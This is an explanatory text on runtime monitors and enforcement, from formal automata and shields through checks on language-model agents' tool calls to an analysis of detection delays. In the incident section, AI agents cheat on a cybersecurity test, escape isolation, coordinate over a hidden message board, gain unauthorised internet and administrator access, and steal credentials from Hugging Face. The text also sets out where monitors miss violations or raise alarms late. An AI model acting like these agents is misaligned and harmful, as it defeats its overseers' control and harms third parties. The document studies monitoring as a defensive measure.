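A monitor that sits between a program and its actions can stop a forbidden action before it happens, whereas brakes act on a danger that already exists. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that examine each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break a rule. For example, to enforce "send no messages after reading a file", the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

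Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has no information about future steps, so it must reject any partial execution that would break the rule if it ended there, even if the program might have corrected the problem later.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call this kind of monitor a truncation automaton and compare it with three that can also change the program's actions:

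| Monitor | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Truncation automaton** | Stop the program | Stop it before it sends a message after reading a file |
| **Suppression automaton** | Stop the program or drop single actions | Drop a login without authentication and wait for one with it |
| **Insertion automaton** | Stop the program or add actions | Show the driver a ticket when a cable-car passenger boards without showing one |
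| **Edit automaton** | All of these | Hold actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable |

An edit automaton can delay an action by dropping it and inserting it later, or replace it by inserting a different one.

Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions for enforcement. Soundness means the resulting actions always obey the rule, and transparency means the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. These conditions resemble completeness and correctness for alarms, but errors have different consequences. A false alarm in a log wastes someone's time, while one in an enforcer could make a vehicle brake hard in traffic.

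A monitor that can suppress or insert actions cannot always enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues show that truncation, suppression and insertion automata can enforce exactly the same rules, the safety properties, when a program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next. This is because a monitor that has changed a sequence cannot go back and reproduce the original if a later action makes the original acceptable.

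Dropping or adding actions lets a monitor enforce more if some different sequences count as equivalent. In the login example, an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one counts as equivalent to the authenticated login alone, so the monitor can drop the unauthenticated one.

Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, used edit automata to protect industrial controllers from malware. The automata ran on separate hardware, dropped incorrect commands and issued commands themselves when a controller failed to act correctly. The researchers tested them on a simulated water-treatment plant against five kinds of malware. The design assumes attackers do not alter the signals inside the sensors or on the way to the controllers, so enforcement depends on accurate observations.

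A monitor can enforce a rule without repairing the service. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a server that must answer each request before it accepts another. A faulty server sometimes accepts a second request before answering the first. One of the paper's monitors enforces the rule by suppressing further requests until the server answers. But the monitor never supplies the missing answer, so a user could wait forever.

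### Violations that a monitor can detect but not prevent

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it does not control the events that violate them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot enforce this rule by terminating the program, because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program, but the person waiting still does not get the resource.

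Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore divide actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules with the same time limit:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins until the time is up.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as the limit passes, but it cannot prevent one.

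The second rule is unenforceable because a monitor cannot stop the clock. Suppose three time units have passed since a request without a delivery. The run still obeys the rule, and the delivery may still arrive in time, so a transparent monitor has to let the run continue. If the clock ticks again before the delivery arrives, the run breaks the rule. Basin and colleagues show that a rule is enforceable only if every violation results from an action the monitor can prevent.

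The vehicle's rule about unreported objects fails this condition because the monitor cannot stop a crate from sliding into the lane. The engineers could change the rule to cover the list of objects that the detector passes to the planning software, and allow 0.3 s for each object to appear on it. The monitor could then add any object that the radar had registered to the list. It needs at most 0.25 s when it acts on a single disagreement, so it would enforce the new rule whenever the radar worked. But it would also add the radar's phantom objects.

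In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) divide actions by whether the monitor can block them, insert them, do both or do neither. For example, it may be able to block an email but unable to write one for the program. The same distinction explains why a detection requirement can be achievable when a delivery deadline is not. Both require a response within a fixed time, but the monitor can issue an alarm itself, while it may be unable to make the delivery.

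### Preventing violations without detecting any

A monitor can also prevent every violation without detecting any. Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor conservative if it is sound but not necessarily transparent. Such a monitor may ignore the program and always output the same harmless actions, or none at all. A more useful example is a mechanical limiter that keeps a vehicle below 13 m/s, which enforces a speed limit without detecting speeding.

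Restrictions like these can make a system useless. A vehicle could obey every rule against driving into things by never moving. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) describes a design in which components propose changes to the system's state, and a change takes effect only if it satisfies the rules. Gopinath points out that a system could satisfy limits on behaviour while refusing every useful task. The specification therefore also needs a lower bound, a set of behaviours the system must remain able to carry out.

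### Shields

Blocking the final step before a violation is often too late for a physical system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, so the monitor must act while nothing is visibly wrong. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, criticise classical enforcement for the same reason, because it changes a system's behaviour only when the trace is about to break the rule.

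A **shield** is an enforcer that looks ahead using a model of the environment. It can give a learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the controller's choice and replace an unsafe one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to calculate which states are safe:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
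2. Add every state from which the environment can force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the system does next.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of dangerous states, whatever the environment does. In one example, a drone flies over a grid while the wind may push it off course. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way. That cell is therefore dangerous even though the drone has not hit anything, and the shield has to keep the drone out of it.

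This guarantee depends on the model. If the model leaves out something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. If the calculation shows that no safe action exists, engineers have to relax the rule or change the system.

If the model allows a crate to appear at any distance, the vehicle's only safe choice is to stand still. To guarantee that the vehicle avoids collisions while driving at 15 m/s, the engineers have to assume that no object appears in the lane less than 30.75 m ahead and that objects do not move towards the vehicle. The 0.5 s detection bound contributes to the guarantee only under these assumptions.

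Shields can also use probabilities instead of the worst case. They usually limit the risk over a fixed period, because even a tiny risk at each step makes a violation almost certain eventually. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which one action has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state and another is safe. If the limit is a 10% risk over four steps, the system may take the risky action once. Taking it twice raises the total risk to 19%, so a shield that judged each action separately could exceed the limit.

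### Runtime assurance and the safety margin

**Runtime assurance** adds a small, verified monitor to a system that is too complex to verify. In a design called Simplex, the monitor switches from a capable but untrusted controller to a simple, trusted fallback controller when the system approaches danger.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a drone must stay inside a fence. Let v be its top speed, D the longest time from crossing a trigger line to the alarm, and R the time until the fallback starts to slow the drone. The drone can travel vD before the alarm and vR before it begins to slow. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it travels another v²/(2a). The trigger line must therefore lie at least this far inside the fence:

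margin = v(D + R) + v²/(2a)

This is the same calculation as for the vehicle's stopping distance. D covers the delays in sensing, sampling and reporting, which make up the bound δ + h + η discussed earlier.

Suppose a drone flies at up to 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with a detection delay D of 0.1 s and a response delay R of 0.15 s. It can travel 0.2 m during detection, 0.3 m during the response and 0.5 m while braking, so it needs a 1 m margin from each wall. In a room 10 m square, the untrusted learned controller can use the inner 8 m by 8 m, or 64% of the floor. If D rises to 1 s, the margin becomes 2.8 m and the usable area shrinks to 19%. Slow detection can still be safe, but it leaves the learned controller much less space to operate.

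The monitor in this design checks a stricter rule than the one the system must obey. The system must stay inside the fence, but the monitor detects when it crosses a trigger line within the fence. A bound on how long that detection takes gives the fallback time to act before the system leaves the fence.

de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, built such a system with a small drone and a motion-capture system with six cameras. A person steered the drone with a game controller, because human commands are as hard to predict as those of a learned component. At each check, the enforcer either passed on the command or replaced it with a safe one. Its margin had two parts: the distance the drone could travel between checks, and the distance it could still travel towards the fence after a correction.

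The enforcer's calculations sometimes took too long, and the researchers could not establish a worst-case execution time for them. So they added a second enforcer that commanded the drone to hover if no command was ready just before the deadline. In their experiments, this kept the drone inside the fence when the main calculation ran late. However, the late command could still arrive afterwards, based on an old position, so engineers have to decide for each application whether to use or discard such commands.

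The fallback must be safe in the state where it takes over. Hovering works for this drone while its battery lasts, but an aeroplane cannot hover. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid one collision but cause another.

### When detection is the better choice

Prevention may be impossible because the monitor does not control the event, as with the clock and the crate, or because no safe action remains. Detection can still help by limiting the damage, as the late alarm does at 25 m. Cassar notes that a response to one violation can also aim to prevent the same error from recurring or leading to other errors.

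Prevention can also cost more than the harm it avoids. Suppose a learned system approves up to 30 refunds a minute, each worth at most €20. Having staff check every refund first could mean 43,200 checks a day. If a monitor instead detects faulty approvals within five minutes and staff need another minute to stop the system, it can make at most 180 refunds in that time, worth €3,600. More generally,

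maximum loss = (D + R) × maximum rate of actions × maximum loss per action

Software can enforce the rate limit and the €20 limit without judging whether any particular refund is right. These limits turn the detection bound into a limit on the total loss, since even a short delay could be expensive without them.

Waiting also gives the monitor more evidence. A monitor that decides before an action must predict whether the action will cause harm, and a cautious monitor blocks many harmless actions. Once an action is blocked, no one can observe whether it would have caused harm. After an action, the monitor may have the actual result, such as a customer's complaint about a wrong refund. If staff can still correct the error then, a later, more accurate alarm may do less harm overall than an early one that often interrupts normal work.

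### Actions that nobody can undo

The case for detection is much weaker when a single action can cause serious and permanent harm. Every violation of a safety property is permanent in the formal sense, but not every violation does lasting harm. A vehicle may drive on without damage after a crate goes unreported for a fifth of a second, but a stranger who has seen a leaked password can't be made to forget it. Ligatti and colleagues similarly observe that there is no way to "un-access" a restricted resource.

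If an action causes irreversible harm as soon as it is taken, even an alarm with no delay is too late. Statistical monitors are especially unsuitable as the only protection against such actions. The CUSUM monitor described earlier needs at least six errors before it can raise an alarm. If each error permanently deletes a different person's records, at least six people lose theirs before the alarm, though it may still protect others.

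Delaying an action can leave time to cancel it. If a mail server holds every outgoing message for 60 s, a monitor has that long to find a leaked password and cancel the message. This delay may be acceptable for ordinary email, but a vehicle cannot hold back its steering commands for a minute.

Delaying an action also fails when the program needs the action's result before it can continue. Khoury and Hallé give the example of a monitor that would have to observe how a program handles the reply to an email to determine whether the email should be sent. The monitor cannot simulate sending the email, because the reply will come only if the email is actually sent. It has to allow or block the email using the information available beforehand, which is why some systems check a language-model agent's tool calls before they run.

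## How well does runtime checking work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, sending an email or transferring money. It acts through **tool calls**, each of which names a tool and its arguments, and receives a result after each call. The trace is the sequence of these calls and results. The software that runs the calls can log each one, so the trace is easy to record. Determining what a call means is harder, for example whether an attachment contains a customer record.

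Many violations appear only in a combination of tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account that appears only in an attacker's email. A monitor can tell the runs apart only by comparing the payment with the results of the earlier calls.

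Detection delay matters both in seconds and in the number of actions the agent takes before the alarm. If an alarm comes two tool calls late, the agent has taken two more actions, whether they took a second or an hour. If a call sends an email that can't be recalled, the alarm has to come before the call runs.

A monitor that enforces limits by counting steps can miscount. One call may make several facts true at once, and *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* points out that the monitor must record them all at the same time point. Recording them one after another makes every limit that counts steps inaccurate. Ferrando (2026) observes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that discarding diagnostic events also causes errors, because it can make an old approval seem recent.

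### From an ordinary sentence to a verdict

Suppose a company has the rule "no customer record may be sent outside the company without approval". Engineers first choose **predicates**, which are conditions that are true or false at each step:

- customer(r): r is a customer record
- send(r, x): the agent sends r to recipient x
- external(x): x is outside the company
- approved(r, x): an authorised person approves sending r to x

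If an approval lasts 24 hours, the rule becomes

G ∀r ∀x ((send(r, x) ∧ customer(r) ∧ external(x)) → O≤24 h approved(r, x))

where ∀ means "for every". In words, whenever the agent sends a customer record to an outside recipient, someone must have approved sending that record to that recipient within the last 24 hours. This notation is **metric first-order temporal logic**, which extends metric temporal logic with statements about all records and recipients.

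| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A manager approves sending record 17 to an auditor, and the agent sends it 12 hours later | not yet decided |
| The same, but the agent sends it 48 hours later | violated |
| A manager approves record 17, and the agent sends record 18 | violated |
| The agent writes "approved" and sends record 17 | violated |

Kekatos and colleagues ran a similar 24-hour consent rule in MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after consent.

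The formula can be wrong even if the monitor checks it perfectly. If an engineer writes "approved" without r and x, one approval permits the agent to send every record to anyone. Language models make comparable mistakes when they translate rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule about bulk calendar changes that lost the word "bulk" in translation, so the monitor raised a false alarm when an agent moved a single event. In tests reported in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), OpenAI's o1 model turned a vague rule about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

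*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agent safety and calls specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The planning language is not temporal logic, so the error rate may differ for rules like the one above.

Predicates can also be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes such as "financial" and "export" by looking for keywords in their names. This matched a person's classification for 47 of 54 tools. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Ferrando notes that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval, so the approval predicate must check a system that records decisions by authorised people.

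The trace may be incomplete. If a manager approves a transfer by telephone and nobody logs it, the monitor raises a false alarm. If a script sends a record and the trace shows only that the script started, the monitor misses the violation. Missing details can also create critical pairs. In Ferrando's example, a monitor that does not record which task an approval belongs to may apply that approval to another task.

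### Checking a call before it runs

AgentSpec checks each proposed action against rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For the customer-record rule, the trigger would be a pending email, the condition would combine the predicates, and the response could be to ask a user for permission. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider, in which case safety depends on the model's next action.

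Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on 750 risky instructions to a coding agent. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run (79%). That share rises to 91% after excluding two kinds of task where the code did not contain the intended flaw. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds on average. The rules were based on descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results provide little evidence about risks that nobody anticipated.

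Ferrando proves that a check before each action prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the check.
- Checks and actions happen one at a time, so that each check uses an up-to-date history.
- The check rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the check itself, stops the action.

Without the second condition, two simultaneous exports could both pass on an approval that covers only one, because neither is in the history yet when the other is checked.

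The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If it treats a blocked email as a permanent violation, it may block every later call, including approved ones. Ferrando recommends checking whether the current request is permissible and recording the failed attempt in a separate log.

### Checking the whole trace

Li and colleagues designed VIGIL for agents that use **skills**, which are reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and tools. The instructions often contain rules, but nothing enforces them. VIGIL works in three stages:

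1. It converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a shortened output.
2. A language model translates the skill's written rules into a small formal language, using only names that occur in the trace.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, checks each rule against the events. If they conflict, it identifies the call responsible.

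In one recorded run, an agent had to find moving objects in video from a car. It estimated the camera's motion, used that estimate to locate the objects and then checked the format of the final output. The rules required it to validate the motion estimate before using it, but it never did. No single call was wrong on its own, but VIGIL detected the violation by searching for an earlier validation of that estimate and finding none.

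VIGIL can check a pending call against the trace so far, or audit a finished run. Some rules can only be settled at the end of a run, so Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use provisional verdicts in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. If a rule requires a response at some point in a session, a missing response is a provisional violation until the session ends and a permanent one afterwards. For a safety property such as the customer-record rule, they prove that checking during the run and auditing afterwards give the same result if the rule's assumptions about the environment hold, but an audit comes too late to stop the email.

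Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which contained a violation. They compared it with AgentSpec, with a language model that judged the whole trace, and with Progent, which restricts the calls an agent may make.

| Monitor | Violations detected, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

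VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (its precision). When Li and colleagues stopped it from reading the arguments of calls, recall fell to 63.9%. Much of its advantage therefore came from knowing which file or value each call used. On another set of 629 runs, where most violations could be detected from a single call, VIGIL detected 298 and the language-model judge detected 297.

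The precision would be much lower where violations are rare. Almost half of the 152 runs contained a violation. If only 1 run in 100 did, the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones in 10,000 runs, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

A second test used 216 runs with real skill bundles from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 as violations. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date, but the agent continued even though its version check did not confirm a suitable version. NVIDIA acknowledged a different problem, in which missing instructions led an agent to resubmit failed jobs to expensive processors without limit. The confirmed violations all came from alarms, so the test does not measure recall. It also replaced external programs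 with stand-ins that only logged the commands, so VIGIL did not block any real effects.

The solver took 0.27 s per trace on average, but the whole process took 4.38 s because the language model had to translate the rules. A company could translate each skill's rules once and reuse them.

### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) is designed to warn before a violation is imminent. It describes each moment of a run by a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". From recorded runs, it counts how often the agent moves from one combination of predicates (a state) to another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from one state, so the model gives that transition a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to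 calculate the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, and it intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

In simulated household tasks, the intervention was either to stop the agent or to add a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

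At θ = 0.9, warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it, but left more unsafe outcomes.

Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios with Baidu's Apollo software, which does not use a language model. It gave a warning before every violation, but the long warnings came with many false alarms:

| Threshold θ | Average warning time, by scenario | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
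|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning time, 38.66 s, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, the average warning time in one scenario was 0.01 s, shorter than the roughly 0.1 s each check took.

ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, its estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. It does not guarantee that it will detect each violation. Wang and Wei calculate that the guarantee requires 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and that a weaker version requires 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. They used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the monitors they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant about the past.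 If the agent's next step depends on an instruction from ten steps ago that no predicate records, more data will not correct the model.

### Replaying recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to existing recordings of agent runs. Each rule required approval before one class of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attack sequences in the STAC collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo collection on agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, which is too many for automatic blocking.

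Three other monitoring programs gave the same results as MonPoly on STAC, so a software error is unlikely to explain them. The main problem was the recordings. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" had the same effect as "no payment". A simple list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts.

A more selective rule used more of the history, flagging only payments to accounts that had not appeared in earlier transaction records rather than every payment. In the banking tests, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Such a rule depends on trustworthy records, because false records will make the monitor's results wrong.

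In the successful AgentDojo attacks, the general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the alarm came early, the median lead was one call. Some early alarms may have been about unrelated actions, because the same rules often flagged harmless runs. The recordings have no timestamps, so the lead in seconds is unknown.

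τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, has better recordings. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure how well a monitor detects attacks.

### What recorded traces cannot show about live agents

Kekatos and colleagues flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, but this figure doesn't measure how many tasks would have failed if a monitor had blocked the agent's calls. The runs were recorded without interruption. After a blocked call, the agent might have asked for approval, given up or tried another action, which could have changed every later call.

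Experiments with live agents have given very different results. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often took a different unsafe action. In the simulated missions of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification*, blocking prevented every violation, and about four in five blocked runs still reached a permitted outcome. The tasks, rules and agents all differed, so neither result can serve as a general estimate. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

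Replaying old recordings also cannot show how a newer model would behave or whether a monitor would keep up with many agents working at once.

### Can the guarantee be formal if a language model judges the predicates?

Some monitors use a language model to decide whether predicates are true and then apply exact logic to its answers. In *MENTOR* (2026), for example, a language model converts task descriptions and some tool outputs into labels, and a deterministic program uses those labels to decide which calls are safe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes a similar system, TemporalGuard, which converts conversation messages into true or false statements.

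The formal guarantee for such a system is that the verdict is right if the labels are right. This rules out errors in the logic and makes each decision easier to audit, but it does not limit how often the labels are wrong. If a model fails to recognise 5% of customer records, the monitor will miss violations that involve those records, however carefully engineers have verified the rest of the system. Small error rates also add up. If a model labels each call correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 61% chance of labelling every call in a 50-call run correctly.

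A person can review the rules a language model drafts before anyone relies on them, but can't do the same for its judgements about whether a predicate holds for a new message, which have to be made during the run. VIGIL uses a language model only to draft rules, but if it translates them again for each run, there may be no time to review them.

Using predicates that ordinary code can evaluate avoids errors of judgement. *AgentLTL* (2026) lets engineers write rules directly about tools and their arguments, so no language model has to translate them. Xiao and colleagues also use only deterministic predicates, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool. But these predicates cover fewer kinds of harm. On R-Judge, a collection in which many violations depend on what a message means, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules detected only 23.6% of unsafe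 runs.

Rules about meaning may need a language model, but a monitor can treat the model's answers differently from established facts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* uses four verdicts to separate definite answers from provisional ones, so a component with only a provisional answer cannot issue a definite refusal. Engineers can also measure how often the model is wrong. If it recognises all of 300 randomly chosen customer records, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of such records. They need to repeat the test when the model or the records change.

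## How long has detection taken in real incidents?

Published accounts of real incidents rarely state a detection delay. A reader usually has to work it out from five times:

- **Onset:** the violation begins.
- **First signal:** a person or a monitor observes something that could reveal it.
- **Recognition:** people with the power to stop the violation understand what is happening.
- **Response:** they take the first step to stop it.
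- **Harm:** the first damage occurs.

Detection delay, as defined earlier, ends at the alarm, but in the incidents below, the time between the alarm and someone recognizing the problem mattered at least as much. Harm can occur at any point in this process.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many agents tried to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

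The problem began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents first left a message for each other on 12 May, on an internal service that supplied software packages. On 26 May, agents used the same service to reach the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some cases of unauthorized internet access.

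On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about network scanning. Responders traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised access and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July.

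The table separates the earlier misuse of the package service from the intrusion into Hugging Face, which the two companies discovered separately. Times are in UTC.

| | Misuse of the package service | Intrusion, as Hugging Face found it | Intrusion, as OpenAI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 26 May, 18:24 | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| First signal | Late May | Not published | 16 July, Hugging Face's announcement |
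| Recognition | 5 July | Between 13 and 16 July | 20 July |
| Response | 5 July | By 16 July | 19 July, 17:37 |
| Harm | Outage late on 4 July | From 11 July | From 11 July |

In the first column, recognition came 40 days after the onset, and only after the service had failed. The alarm of 27 June had come within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. Such an alarm could satisfy the bounded alarm pattern without preventing anything.

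The second column is less exact because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week" without giving a day. If the week began on Monday, the detection came at least 43 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that the company lost time because of the weekend, although it does not say so.

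The onset is also open to argument. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The earliest took place on a third party's system, where Hugging Face could not have observed them. Counting from them would add two days to the delay. During training, an agent had used a leaked Hugging Face access token on 13 May, and others did the same on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion, but anyone whose rule was "no unauthorised use of accounts" would have to count from 13 May.

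OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement and asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, almost six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. That alarm was for a different attack, on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken full control of a machine outside their test environment. No one at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. On 29 July, the company found and shut down one more version from the same family of models.

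The harm to Hugging Face included stolen credentials and four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the test.

Wijk and colleagues worked with more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and their account supports the order of events from 8 to 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, or check its report. The times of the alarms and the response therefore come only from OpenAI.

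### OpenAI's 30-minute goal

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system has "surfaced" concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If the activity likely violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

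The time from onset to pause has three parts:

S + N + P

S is the time from the onset until the monitoring system surfaces the activity, N is the time from then until the alert, and P is the time from the alert until staff pause the work. The goal limits N to 30 minutes, and the second rule limits P to about 30 minutes. Neither limits S, so the goal bounds notification time but not detection time. If the system took three days to surface an intrusion and staff received the alert 20 minutes later, OpenAI would have met its goal.

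It is also unclear when S ends. In OpenAI's design, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Activity could count as surfaced when a detector first flags it or when the last investigator confirms it. Under the second reading, the time investigators take also has no limit.

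In July, S could have been long without much damage to Hugging Face. The agents regained internet access 76.5 hours before they first extracted secrets from its servers. If N and P had each taken 30 minutes, a monitor that surfaced the activity within 75 hours of that access could have prevented the extraction, provided that the pause stopped every agent involved. Counting instead from when the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, and allowing the same time for N and P, a monitor would have had less than 12 hours to surface the activity in time to prevent administrator-level access to several clusters.

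OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but it was not running them on these tests, so no value of S would have described the tests. The new monitoring is required for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. The goal does not apply to work outside those categories.

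The pause rule may matter more than the 30 minutes. On 27 June, the staff understood a good deal about what the agents were doing and let the run continue, whereas under the new rule doubt is a reason to stop. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a person or system must first classify the activity correctly, and scanning inside a research network might not qualify. The pause also still depends on people, though OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

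A rule that requires conclusive proof within half an hour will also interrupt harmless work. How often this happens depends on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI does report that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch.

### Would the new monitoring have been early enough?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were active for three days beforehand and often wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and breaking into systems.

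However, OpenAI made this estimate retrospectively, for a single incident whose outcome it already knew. For its review of past runs, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It does not say how much of that adjustment went into the system on which the estimate is based. A monitor tuned on one attack should detect that attack well but may do worse on others.

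Even a fair test would be only one trial. By the calculation used earlier for the hypothetical vehicle, detecting one violation out of one leaves the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at 95%. The estimate also doesn't include how many false alarms the same settings would have caused in ordinary runs.

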